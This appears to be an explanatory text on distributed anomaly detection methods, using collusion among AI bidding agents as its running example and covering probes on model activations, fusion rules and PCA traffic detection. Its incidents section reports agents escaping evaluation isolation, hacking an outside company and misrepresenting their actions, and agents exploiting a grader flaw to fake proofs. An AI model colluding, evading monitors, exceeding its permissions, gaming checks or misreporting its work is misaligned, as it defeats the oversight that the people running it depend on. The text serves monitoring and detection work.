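# Centralised fusion, decision-level fusion and correlation-based detection in distributed anomaly detection

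## What distributed anomaly detection is and where the three approaches come from

Distributed anomaly detection is the task of noticing that something is wrong in a system whose data come from many separate sources, such as sensors along a pipeline, computers in a network, bidders in an auction, or AI agents working on a shared project. Detecting an anomaly at a single source is already hard, because someone has to define normal behaviour. With many sources, it is harder still because the anomaly may not be visible at any one of them.

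Suppose six AI agents bid for contracts on behalf of six firms. For each contract, every agent sends the buyer one message with a price, which for simplicity is either low or high. An honest agent quotes low about half the time, independently of the others. Over twenty contracts, agents A and B each quote low ten times, and their messages look unremarkable. But on every contract, exactly one of the two quotes low. A given pair of honest agents would do this by chance in about one in a million sets of twenty contracts. Someone who reads only one agent's messages won't find this pattern.

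A suspicious pattern may still have an innocent explanation. A firm that has just won a contract has less spare capacity and might bid high for the next one, so two rivals could take turns winning without any agreement. More often, the sources share an input, a task or an underlying model. Such a *common cause* can make honest sources behave alike, which is a persistent problem when inferring collusion from a pattern.

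### The vocabulary of detection

Each source of data is a *node*; here the nodes are the six bidding agents. The *fusion centre* combines information from the nodes and makes the decision about the whole system. It could be, for example, an office within the buyer's organisation that looks for rigged bids.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal cases in which the detector raises an alarm. For example, a detector might raise an alarm whenever any two of the six agents have alternated perfectly so far. After five contracts, it would flag about 38% of honest groups, because six agents make fifteen pairs and any pair can alternate by luck. After ten contracts, it would flag about 1.5%. Whether that is low enough depends on how many cases there are. In *Anomaly Detection*, a survey of the field, Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) point out that network security data run to millions of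 records, so a false-alarm rate of even a few percent can overwhelm an analyst.

*Recall* is the share of true cases that a detector catches at a stated false-alarm rate. If A and B are colluding but break their pattern at random on one contract in twenty, the chance that they follow it on ten contracts in a row is about 60%. The detector just described therefore has a recall of about 60% at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%.

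Both figures depend on the alarm threshold, but *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a random true case scores above a random normal one. If the score is the number of contracts on which the most regular pair alternated, an AUROC of 0.9 means that a random colluding group outscores a random honest group nine times in ten. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

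The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the data if something is wrong, divided by their probability if nothing is. Suppose that, when A and B collude, a secret coin toss decides which of them quotes low. Then

- the probability of their twenty pairs of bids under collusion is (1/2)^20;
- the probability of the same bids from two honest agents is (1/4)^20;
- the ratio is 2^20, or about a million.

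The probability of A's bids alone is (1/2)^20 whether A is colluding or honest, so their likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and A's record alone contains no information about the collusion. The likelihood ratio matters because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, when both hypotheses are fully specified, no test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher recall than the test that raises an alarm when this ratio is large.

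*Activations* are the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it reads or writes text. When agent A composes its bid, the model behind it produces long lists of them for every word. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations. For example, a probe trained on activations from agents with and without instructions to collude might give agent A a suspicion score of 0.8. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) use probes as sensors, one for each agent, in their benchmark of collusion detectors. They also mention a follow-up study in which colluding agents knew that someone was monitoring them. The probes still ranked cases about as well as before, but recall at a fixed threshold could fall sharply, so it is worth having both AUROC and recall.

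### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

In their survey, Chandola and colleagues separate anomalies into three types. A point anomaly is a single observation that is odd compared with the rest of the data, such as a card payment far above what the cardholder normally spends. A contextual anomaly is odd only in its setting. Their example is a shopper who usually spends about $100 a week but spends $1,000 in Christmas week, for whom a $1,000 purchase in July would be an anomaly.

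A *collective anomaly* is a set of observations that is abnormal together, although each may look normal alone. "Anomaly Detection: A Survey" gives the example of an electrocardiogram in which a low value that occurs in every heartbeat persists for far too long. According to the survey, point anomalies can occur in any data, but collective anomalies can occur only where the observations are related in time, in space or as parts of a network. The types can overlap, since a point or collective anomaly can also depend on context.

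Collusion is usually a collective anomaly for two reasons. By definition it takes at least two agents, and the harm lies in how their actions fit together. Colluders also have a motive to look ordinary. Chandola and colleagues list as a general difficulty of the field that malicious adversaries adapt until their behaviour appears normal. The easiest way for a colluding agent to adapt is to keep each message unremarkable and coordinate through the pattern across messages, which a reader of single messages will not see.

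Collusion can also produce a point anomaly. If an agent writes "let us both keep prices up", that message is anomalous by itself, and a keyword filter might catch it. More importantly, the type of an anomaly depends on what someone measures. The bids of A and B are a collective anomaly, since neither record looks unusual alone. But A's activations might look unusual alone, because a model that is following a secret plan may compute something different from a model that is not, even while it writes the same price. If so, the same collusion is a collective anomaly in the text and a point anomaly in the activations. Anyone who puts a separate probe on each agent is assuming this. Rose and colleagues describe one test environment in which agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. That is a good reason to look beyond the text, though it does not establish what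 a single agent's activations will show.

### The three approaches

In *centralised fusion*, all nodes send their raw data to a fusion centre, which runs a single test on all the data together. In the bidding example, the buyer's office receives the table of bids from six agents on twenty contracts and calculates how probable the whole table is under collusion and under honest bidding.

In *decision-level fusion*, each node reduces its data to a local score or verdict, and a centre combines the results. Six local monitors each score how suspicious one agent seems, and the centre adds the scores, takes the largest, or counts votes. This uses few resources and often works well, but it fails completely on A and B if the monitors see only bids. Each agent's bids look honest on their own, so the six scores are uninformative, as is their sum.

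*Correlation-based detection* means raising an alarm because the statistical relation between nodes is abnormal, regardless of how each node looks on its own. For each pair of bidders, the office counts how often exactly one of the two was low, without judging whether either bidder's prices are strange. The count should be near ten out of twenty for an honest pair, but it is twenty for A and B.

### Where the division comes from

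The division into three approaches seems to be recent. Rose and colleagues stated it in the first version of their paper, in April 2026. They called collusion a collective anomaly, presented the three approaches as paradigms for detecting anomalies in distributed systems, and credited the 2009 survey.

Chandola and colleagues' survey does not seem to draw this three-way division. It sorts techniques mainly by the branch of research that produced them: classification, nearest neighbours, clustering, statistics, information theory and spectral methods. It treats contextual anomalies separately. A short passage on sensor networks notes that data collected in many places call for a distributed approach, and the closing remarks name distributed detection as a direction for future work, with the added problem that the data at each site may need to be kept private. The survey also cites work that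 models the correlation between time series that evolve together, and remarks that finding anomalies in an aircraft involves modelling how its components interact. None of these brief mentions amounts to a scheme. The survey omits techniques for collective anomalies, which Chandola and colleagues judged too different from the rest, and refers readers to a longer version for a brief review. It is therefore a better source for the concept of a collective anomaly, which it does include, than for the three-way division.

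The first two approaches have a long history in other fields. For decades, engineers who combine readings from several sensors have distinguished data-level fusion, which merges raw measurements, from feature-level fusion, which merges summaries such as the main frequency in each signal, and decision-level fusion, which merges conclusions. Statistical signal processing similarly distinguishes centralised detection, where the fusion centre receives every observation, from decentralised detection, where each sensor must first compress its observations, perhaps to a single bit. Centralised fusion, as used here, is data-level fusion followed by one joint test. Decision-level fusion has its usual meaning, extended slightly to include merging local scores as well as verdicts. This extension is natural because, as Chandola and colleagues note, most detectors output either a score or a label, and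 a score lets the analyst choose the threshold later. Feature-level fusion is not a separate approach among the three.

Correlation-based detection has different origins, in economists' tests for rigged bids and in computer security. Rose and colleagues, for instance, point to earlier use of similarity tests against sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many participants. These tests can expose the attack because the supposedly separate participants behave too much alike.

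This mixed ancestry explains an awkwardness in the division. "Centralised" and "decision-level" tell us where information is combined and how much of it has survived by then. "Correlation-based" tells us what the test looks for. These are answers to two separate questions, and a detector can have any combination of them:

| What the fusion centre receives | Test for odd nodes | Test for odd relations between nodes |
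|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Compare every bid with the normal range of prices | Count how often each pair of bidders alternates |
| Local scores or verdicts | Add up the six suspicion scores | Check whether two agents' scores rise and fall together over time |

The top right cell is both centralised fusion and correlation-based detection. The bottom right cell is correlation-based detection applied to data compressed in the way that defines decision-level fusion. Rose and colleagues encountered this overlap in the April version, where they had to label one of their five detection methods a hybrid when assigning them to the three approaches.

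The main text of the current version drops the division and starts from hypothesis testing. One hypothesis about the whole group is that nobody colludes, and the other is that some subgroup does. Because the colluding subgroup is unknown, the second hypothesis is a large family of hypotheses, one for each possible group. Six agents already form 57 possible groups of two or more. Rose and colleagues derive ways of combining evidence across that family and compare them with simpler rules of thumb. They know of no test that is best for every group size and signal strength, and suspect that none exists.

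This is the better starting point for theory, because a hypothesis test begins with what differs between honest and colluding groups. Where to do the computing is a separate, practical matter. The three names are still useful for describing what people build, as long as they aren't treated as rivals on one scale. Centralised fusion can in principle do whatever the other two can, since every local score and every correlation can be computed from the full raw data. So if a correlation test beats "centralised" detection, the particular joint test may have been a poor one, or it may have been trained on too few examples of normal groups.

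### Two incidents in 2026

For AI agents, this was mostly a laboratory problem until the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI ran an internal evaluation of its models' cybersecurity skills in which agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, and many of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

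With this much data, investigators who collect everything in one place may still be unable to read it all themselves. The investigators had the board's contents and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and they had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable. Some of the raw data were also false, because agents had managed to misrepresent some of their own actions, always on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated.

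OpenAI's own monitoring was a kind of distributed detector, and the chronology in its technical report shows that several people saw part of the problem but their observations did not reach the decision-makers. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, after an outage, the company repaired the system that the agents had compromised. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the board or what the agents' messages to each other meant. Evaluations resumed on July 7, the break-in at Hugging Face followed between July 11 and July 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on July 19.

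However, the incident is a weaker example of a collective anomaly than A and B. Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, so a careful reader of a single transcript could have raised the alarm. OpenAI says that the guardrails on its public products, which were not active in this evaluation, would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The incident shows how many nodes and messages a detector may have to handle, but it is not evidence that local monitoring would have failed.

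The second case became public in September. Google DeepMind had given 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them not to cheat. The agents shared a library of every proof that the automatic grader accepted. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026), they had honestly solved 37 problems in about an hour when one agent found a flaw in the grader. The method spread through the library, and within 27 minutes agents had used it to "solve" the remaining 34. About 9% of the agents exploited the flaw outright, another 5% did so after first refusing, and 62% never noticed anything.

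Detecting this poses the same kind of problem as detecting collusion, although it was not collusion in the strict sense, because nothing was secret and the agents had not agreed on a plan. The grader judged one submission at a time and passed each false proof, while the evidence that something had gone wrong was spread across the whole group, with the hardest problems all being marked as solved at once. Similarity between the proofs would probably have been a poor clue without further checks, since all the agents were learning from one library and honest proofs would also have come to resemble one another.

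The remaining 24% of the agents noticed. According to The Next Web, they audited the library, warned others, staged boycotts and filed complaints without being told to. They sent the complaints to a feedback channel that they thought reached the organisers. Nobody monitored the channel during the run, and the researchers read the complaints afterwards.

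## Centralised fusion and the full joint test

In centralised fusion, a fusion centre collects the raw data from every node and models how the nodes behave together under normal conditions. It then reduces each new batch of data to a single number and raises an alarm if that number passes a threshold. In the bidding example, the buyer's office can model normal behaviour by treating every bid as an independent toss of a fair coin, but it still has to choose which number to compute and what threshold to use.

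The threshold is easier to choose. The office decides what false-alarm rate it can tolerate and sets the threshold at the value that honest groups exceed at that rate. It can calculate this value from the model or estimate it from records of past honest groups. Estimating it takes many records, because with only a hundred honest groups, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the single most extreme group.

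### Why the joint likelihood ratio is the best test

If the centre can write down two complete probability distributions for the table of bids, one for normal conditions and one for the anomaly, the best number to calculate is the joint likelihood ratio for the whole table. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933.

The proof is a lot like shopping on a budget. A detector amounts to a list of the tables that will set off the alarm. Adding a table to the list has a cost, which is the table's probability under normal conditions, since that goes towards the false-alarm rate. It also has a value, which is the table's probability under the anomaly, since that goes towards recall. A shopper with a fixed budget should start with whatever gives the most value per unit of cost, and here that is the likelihood ratio. Any other list with the same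 total cost swaps some tables with a high ratio for some with a low one, and so loses recall. (If the budget runs out partway through a table, the exact version of the lemma lets the detector toss a weighted coin for that one.)

Suppose the office suspects A and B in particular, and that these two would break their alternating pattern at random on one contract in twenty. Each contract on which exactly one of them quotes low multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and every other contract multiplies it by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The ratio depends only on how many contracts fit the pattern, so the best test is to count them. Raising an alarm at 17 or more out of twenty gives a false-alarm rate of 0.13% and a recall of 98%. No other test on the same bids has higher recall without more false alarms.

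This assumes the office already suspects the right pair, since the lemma covers one fully specified anomaly and not a family of possible groups.

### Local evidence and dependence

The joint likelihood ratio splits into parts that correspond closely to the three approaches. Suppose node A reports a and node B reports b. Write p₀ for probabilities under normal conditions and p₁ for probabilities under the anomaly. If the nodes are independent under normal conditions, then

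p₀(a, b) = p₀(a) × p₀(b).

Under the anomaly they may be dependent, so the joint probability needs a correction factor d:

p₁(a, b) = p₁(a) × p₁(b) × d(a, b).

This line just defines d. It is above 1 for pairs of reports that turn up together more often than independence would predict, and below 1 for pairs that turn up together less often. Dividing p₁(a, b) by p₀(a, b) and taking logarithms gives

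log [p₁(a, b) / p₀(a, b)] = log [p₁(a) / p₀(a)] + log [p₁(b) / p₀(b)] + log d(a, b).

The joint log likelihood ratio is the sum of the nodes' own log likelihood ratios plus a single term for the dependence among all the nodes, however many there are.

Centralised fusion can use the sum of the local log likelihood ratios and the dependence term, log d. A centre that adds up only the local terms omits log d, while a pure test of dependence uses only log d. For A and B's perfect alternation, the local terms are zero and the dependence term is 20 log 2, or about 13.9.

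Averaged over data from the anomaly, the dependence term equals the mutual information between the nodes, a standard measure of how much we can learn about the other nodes' reports from one node's report. Mutual information is never negative, so a detector that drops the term loses evidence on average, unless the nodes are independent under the anomaly too.

Engineers who combine sensor readings usually write d as a *copula density*, a function that describes the dependence between sensors separately from the distribution of each sensor's readings. *Compressive Sensing-Based Detection with Multimodal Dependent Data* (2017) gives a more general form of the identity that also allows for dependence under normal conditions. The last term is then log (d₁/d₀), with one correction factor for each state. A similar split appears when sensors send only yes-or-no decisions. According to *Fusion of Correlated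 Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018), the best rule for dependent sensors is a weighted sum of the decisions plus a weighted sum of their products.

### Two correlated sensors

Take two sensors whose readings x and y are independent under normal conditions, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under the anomaly, both means rise to 1 and the readings acquire a correlation ρ of 0.8. The local log likelihood ratios are x − ½ and y − ½. With u = x − 1 and v = y − 1, the dependence term is

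log d = −½ log(1 − ρ²) + [2ρuv − ρ²(u² + v²)] / [2(1 − ρ²)].

| Readings (x, y) | Sum of local log ratios | Dependence term | Joint log ratio | Joint likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 3.00 | 0.96 | 3.96 | 52 |
| (3, 1) | 3.00 | −3.04 | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| (0, 0) | −1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 | 0.96 |

A centre that only adds local evidence gives (2, 2) and (3, 1) the same likelihood ratio, about 20. The joint test gives (2, 2) a ratio of 52 but (3, 1) a ratio close to 1, because the anomaly makes the sensors move together and readings so far apart would be unlikely under it. The joint test gives (0, 0) exactly the same ratio as (3, 1).

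If the anomaly leaves the means at 0 and only creates the correlation, the local terms are zero. Readings of (2, 2) then favour the anomaly by about ten to one, and readings of (2, −2) count against it by about five million to one.

However, the loss from ignoring dependence is often small. With the means at 1, the dependence term supplies on average about a third of the evidence when the correlation is 0.8, but about 2% when it is 0.2. *Distributed Bayesian Detection Under Unknown Observation Statistics* (2012) notes that most earlier work assumed independence when the dependence was unknown. That assumption is reasonable for weakly related sensors.

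Adding the local terms is riskier when the sensors share a common cause. Suppose the weather disturbs both sensors, so that their correlation is 0.8 in both states and the anomaly only raises the means. The exact joint log ratio is now (x + y − 1)/1.8. For readings of (2, 2), this gives a likelihood ratio of about 5, whereas the sum of local terms still gives 20. Both readings contain some of the same noise, which the sum counts twice. The cases still rank in the same order, so AUROC would not reveal the mistake, but a threshold based on independence would produce more false alarms than planned.

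### Principal components and network traffic

In practice, the centre rarely has a distribution for the anomaly. A network operator can record months of normal traffic, but cannot assign probabilities to attacks that nobody has tried. Even the dependence between ordinary sensors is hard to determine. In *Fusing Censored Dependent Data for Distributed Detection* (2015), the fusion centre selects the copula with the highest likelihood from a library, but the true dependence may not match any copula in that library.

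The usual approach is to model only normal behaviour and raise an alarm when data fit the model poorly. The Neyman–Pearson lemma does not guarantee that this test is optimal. The test's performance depends on whether anomalies fall where the model assigns low probability.

A well-known example is *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004), which studies backbone networks, where traffic enters at one hub, crosses several links and leaves at another. A sudden surge between two hubs adds the same volume to every link on its path, but it can be nearly invisible on any one link because each link also carries many other flows. Operators already counted the traffic on each link, while measuring every flow separately took a lot of resources. The paper examines whether the link counts, taken together, would reveal a surge.

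The method starts from a traffic matrix, with one row for every ten minutes and one column for every link. A week of traffic gave 1,008 rows, with 49 columns for Sprint's European network and 41 for Abilene, an American academic network. Lakhina and colleagues subtracted each column's mean, then applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction is a pattern of links whose traffic changes together. The first few patterns mostly followed the daily rhythm of traffic, and three or four captured the vast majority of the variation.

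To divide the components into normal and residual subspaces, Lakhina and colleagues went through them in order until they reached one on which the week's traffic moved more than three standard deviations from its mean. They assigned that component and all later ones to the residual subspace, and the earlier ones to the normal. The normal subspace had four dimensions in each of their three datasets.

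Each new row y is then the sum of ŷ, its projection onto the normal subspace, and a remainder ỹ. The alarm statistic is the squared length of ỹ. A formula from industrial process control gives the threshold that normal traffic should exceed with a chosen probability. The formula assumes that traffic follows a joint normal distribution. Lakhina and colleagues had not checked this assumption closely, but they found that the formula worked well.

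If the traffic on two links always rises and falls together, the normal subspace is a line, and ỹ is the distance from it. A surge on one link can push the pair well off the line while both links stay within their usual daily range. This method is centralised fusion, but it works by learning the normal relations between nodes and detecting when they break.

To test the method, Lakhina and colleagues needed a list of true anomalies, which they made by looking for spikes in the underlying flows. With the version of the list that used Fourier analysis to remove regular rhythms, the method caught

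- all 9 anomalies in the first Sprint week, with 1 false alarm in 999 normal intervals;
- 7 of 11 in the second Sprint week, with none in 997;
- 5 of 6 in the Abilene week, with 10 in 1,002.

These results are good, but the numbers are small and the list contained some errors. In a larger test, Lakhina and colleagues inserted artificial surges into every flow at every interval over a day. The method detected 93% of the large ones on Sprint and 90% on Abilene. For comparison, they also removed each link's regular pattern over time separately and added up what was left. No threshold then caught most anomalies without also producing many false alarms, which is fairly direct evidence for modelling the links jointly. They later applied the method to counts of bytes, packets and flows in *Characterization of Network-Wide Anomalies in Traffic Flows* (2004).

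The method cannot detect an anomaly that lies entirely within the normal subspace, because such an anomaly leaves no residual. Lakhina and colleagues thought such an exact alignment with the subspace very unlikely, but they found surges harder to detect in flows that already varied a lot, because the normal subspace tends to align with those flows.

The method would also miss A and B, but for a different reason. The statistic is computed from one row at a time, and every row of the bidding table is ordinary. If 0 stands for a low bid and 1 for a high one, every possible row is equally far from the average honest row. The sign of collusion is that A and B never match in any row. Worse, if the office fits the components to a long record that includes the collusion, the alternation between A and B becomes the strongest pattern in the data and counts as normal.

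### How sensitive the method is to its settings

Lakhina and colleagues presented it as an advantage that their scheme did not rely on any parameter settings. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, disagreed. They ran the original code on a week of data from Abilene and from Geant, a European research network, and inspected the alarms by hand. For traffic grouped by Geant's entry routers, false positives varied between 3.1% and 15.8% as the number of normal components ranged from two to six. For traffic grouped by Geant's input links, they rose from 9.2% to 31.6% between six components and eight. (These percentages appear to be shares of all alarms, so they are not false-alarm rates.)

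The three-standard-deviation rule did not reliably find a good setting. On Geant's routers it produced about three times as many false positives as the best setting, and on Abilene's routers it would have kept no normal components. Ringberg and colleagues tried several other rules and found none reliable. They also showed that a large anomaly can contribute so much variation that it enters the normal subspace, as A and B's alternation would. One drastic event on Geant went largely undetected for this reason.

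Ringberg and colleagues measured how evenly traffic was spread over addresses and ports, whereas the 2004 experiment measured volume. They inspected only the alarms that PCA raised, so they could not estimate how many anomalies it missed. Still, their results give good reason to doubt that PCA will work on a new network without careful tuning. *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* later tried to explain this sensitivity to tuning, using a variant that relates different measurements at a single router. Part of the problem is that PCA ignores the order of the rows, although traffic in one interval resembles traffic in the previous one.

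### Too many features and too few examples

Ringberg and colleagues also require the matrix to have at least as many rows as columns. Geant's flows between pairs of hubs, with four measurements each, would have needed 2,208 rows, or 23 days of data. The Sprint matrix had about twenty rows per column.

Data from AI agents can have a much worse ratio of features to samples. The training part of Rose and colleagues' benchmark has 100 runs, each a discussion among four agents. The main model in the April version was Qwen3-32B. Rose and colleagues do not state its width, but if it is 5,120, one layer supplies 5,120 activations for each agent. Pooling the four agents would then give 20,480 features per run, about 200 times the number of runs.

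At that ratio, the centre cannot compute the full joint test in its usual form. For normally distributed data, the likelihood ratio requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how every feature varies with every other. Here the matrix has about 210 million distinct entries, and the ordinary estimate from 100 runs has no inverse. A simpler classifier fits the training runs too easily. With so many more features than runs, some weighted sum of the features will almost always separate the training runs perfectly, even if the labels are random. Because of this *overfitting*, a perfect score on the training runs is no evidence that the detector works.

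Suppose, as an idealisation, that every feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average colluding run lies 3 units away from the average honest run in some direction. A detector that knew this direction would have an AUROC of 0.98. If it had to estimate the direction from the averages of 50 colluding and 50 honest runs, its AUROC would fall to about 0.59, because small errors in the averages of 20,480 features would together outweigh the real difference.

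Suppose instead that each agent's activations are compressed to one score, and that this loses enough information to reduce the separation from 3 to 2. The detector then has only four numbers to weight, and the same procedure gives an AUROC of about 0.92. The pooled detector would need around 6,800 runs to match that AUROC.

Real activations are strongly correlated, which reduces the effective number of features and therefore the penalty. The probe that produces the scores also has to be trained, but each agent serves as a separate training example for it. Rose and colleagues had 46 usable collusion runs in April, which gives 184 agents to train on and about 28 features per example instead of 200.

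The standard remedy is to reduce the dimension of the pooled data before fitting a model, often with PCA. PCA keeps the directions in which runs differ most, and these may reflect the topic a committee is discussing, such as a liver transplant or an audit, rather than whether the run is anomalous. In the April version, a method that pooled the agents' activations and reduced them to 50 components had an AUROC of 0.64 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for methods that combined four scores. The gap is narrower in the current version. A shortage of training runs is one possible explanation for it.

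### Ordering, privacy and failure

Pooling also requires a decision about which node goes in which column. This is easy for network links, which stay the same from week to week, but agents often have no fixed role from one run to the next. Two colluders among four agents can occupy any of six pairs of columns, and a classifier with separate weights for each column has to learn all six. If the colluders always occupy the same columns in training, the classifier may learn the columns instead of the collusion. This is a risk in Rose and colleagues' training data, where the colluders come first in the list of agents. They avoid it by sorting the agents by suspicion score before pooling. The pooled test then depends on the local scores, and a wrong score can put an agent in the wrong column. A statistic that ignores order, such as an average over all pairs of agents, avoids both problems but may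 discard useful detail.

Some objections to pooling would remain even with unlimited training data. Six rival firms may not mind the buyer seeing their bids, which they send anyway, but they would probably refuse to hand over their agents' activations, which could reveal confidential instructions or costs. Rose and colleagues think access to every agent's activations is realistic when one company runs all the agents, when evaluators test a system before release, when the models are open-weight, or when a provider monitors its own models. If the six agents run on closed models from several providers, no single party has all the activations, and the providers would have to agree to share them.

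Finally, the centre is a single point of failure. An outage there leaves every node unmonitored, and an attacker who takes it over can silence every alarm. Corrupt data from one node can also distort what a pooled model treats as normal for all the nodes, whereas separate detectors would confine the damage to one node's model. The large event on Geant distorted the pooled model in this way without an attacker.

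## Decision-level fusion of local scores and votes

In decision-level fusion, the nodes, or monitors attached to them, compress their data into scores or votes, which the fusion centre combines. A monitor can report that a bidding agent looks suspicious without passing on the agent's activations, so the firms reveal less and the centre has only a few numbers to combine.

The main early application was distributed radar, at a time when transferring data was expensive, according to *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007). Researchers first worked on the two stages separately. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) studied how each sensor should choose its message. *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) took the sensors as given and worked out how the centre should combine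 their votes.

### How to weigh the votes

Suppose the votes are independent under normal conditions, and also independent under the anomaly. The joint likelihood ratio is then a product with one factor for each node. Write rᵢ for the recall of node i and fᵢ for its false-alarm rate. An alarm from node i multiplies the ratio by rᵢ/fᵢ, and silence multiplies it by (1 − rᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ). Taking logarithms turns the product into the Chair–Varshney rule, a weighted sum of the votes:

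log likelihood ratio = Σ log(rᵢ/fᵢ) over the nodes that raise an alarm + Σ log[(1 − rᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ)] over the silent nodes.

The centre raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. In Chair and Varshney's version, the threshold depends on the prior probability of an anomaly and how serious each kind of error is. If the designer can't estimate these, they can instead choose a threshold that gives a tolerable false-alarm rate.

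If a node has a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, its alarm multiplies the likelihood ratio by 7 and its silence divides it by 3. An alarm from a better node, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, multiplies the ratio by 90. This outweighs the silence of three nodes of the first kind, which together divide the ratio by 27. A node that raises alarms equally often with or without an anomaly has a weight of zero. If a node raises alarms more often when there is no anomaly, its alarms count as evidence against one.

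The centre therefore has to know every node's recall and false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is usually easy to estimate from normal data, but recall can depend on the anomaly itself. *Energy-efficient Decision Fusion for Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2018) gives the example of sensors scattered over a field, where each sensor's recall depends on its distance from a target at an unknown position. When recall is unknown, the centre usually ignores the weights and counts the alarms. This loses nothing if all nodes have the same recall and false-alarm rate, because the weighted sum then depends only on the count. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, call this counting method a k-out-of-n rule, since the centre raises an alarm when at least k of the n nodes do.

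### An example with four nodes

Suppose four monitors each watch one agent. Each monitor has a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the monitors err independently. With no alarms, the likelihood ratio is 1/81. With one alarm it is about 0.26, with two it is about 5.4, and with four it is 2,401. If an anomaly has a 50% prior probability and both kinds of error are equally bad, the centre should raise an alarm when at least two monitors do.

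Under normal conditions, two or more of the four agents raise an alarm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 5.2%. If the anomaly affects all four, the same calculation with 0.7 in place of 0.1 gives a recall of 91.6%.

Those likelihood ratios apply only if the anomaly affects every agent. If only two agents are colluding, the monitors of the other two still raise alarms only 10% of the time. None of the four monitors raises an alarm with probability 0.3² × 0.9², or 7.3%, and exactly one does with probability 35.6%, so recall is 57.1%. The false-alarm rate is still 5.2% because normal conditions are unchanged.

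| The centre raises an alarm if | False-alarm rate | Recall, four agents affected | Recall, two affected | Recall, one affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any monitor does | 34.4% | 99.2% | 92.7% | 78.1% |
| at least two do | 5.2% | 91.6% | 57.1% | 19.8% |
| at least three do | 0.4% | 65.2% | 9.7% | 2.0% |

The "any monitor" rule performs much better when few agents are involved, but it flags a third of all normal cases. This share grows with the number of monitors and would reach 88% with twenty. Viswanathan and Varshney report that, with many sensors, both this rule and the rule requiring every sensor to agree are suboptimal.

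### Choosing the local thresholds together

The comparison puts the "any monitor" rule at a slight disadvantage, because the monitors' thresholds suit a different rule. Suppose each monitor's score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for an unaffected agent and 1.81 for an affected one. Voting "suspicious" above 1.28 gives the false-alarm rate of 10% and the recall of 70%. If the monitors raise this threshold to 2.22, each has a false-alarm rate of only 1.3% and a recall of 34%. The "any monitor" rule then has an overall false-alarm rate of 5.2%, the same as the "at least two" rule had before. Its recall is 81.1% when all four agents are affected, 57.7% for two and 36.7% for one. At equal false-alarm rates, the "any monitor" rule is therefore worse than the "at least two" rule for widespread anomalies, about equal for two agents, and better for one.

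The best local thresholds and the best way for the centre to use the votes depend on each other. Tenney and Sandell showed that local thresholds can also depend on one another without a fusion centre, using the case of two sensors with one-bit messages. They proved that, if the observations are independent in each state, each sensor should compare its own likelihood ratio with a threshold, and that the best threshold for one sensor depends on the threshold the other uses.

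The coupling is easiest to see in one of their examples, which Tsitsiklis retells in *Decentralized Detection*. Two sensors each guess which of two states holds. The penalty is 1 if one guess is wrong and some larger amount k if both are. If k is extremely large, the sensors should almost never err together, so they should give different answers nearly all the time. This requires different thresholds even if their instruments are identical.

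That cost function is somewhat artificial, since in most systems only the centre's decision matters. But Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, gives an example in which different thresholds are best even when the only aim is to make the centre's decision as accurate as possible. Two identical sensors each observe a 1, a 2 or a 3, with these probabilities:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 |
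|---|---|---|---|
| First state (call it normal) | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Second state (call it the anomaly) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The two states are equally likely. A sensitive sensor votes for an alarm on a 2 or a 3, and a strict sensor only on a 3. With two sensitive sensors, the centre's lowest possible error rate is 23.6%, and with two strict ones it is 22.2%. With one of each, it is 19/90, or 21.1%. (A centre that received the raw readings would err 18.7% of the time.)

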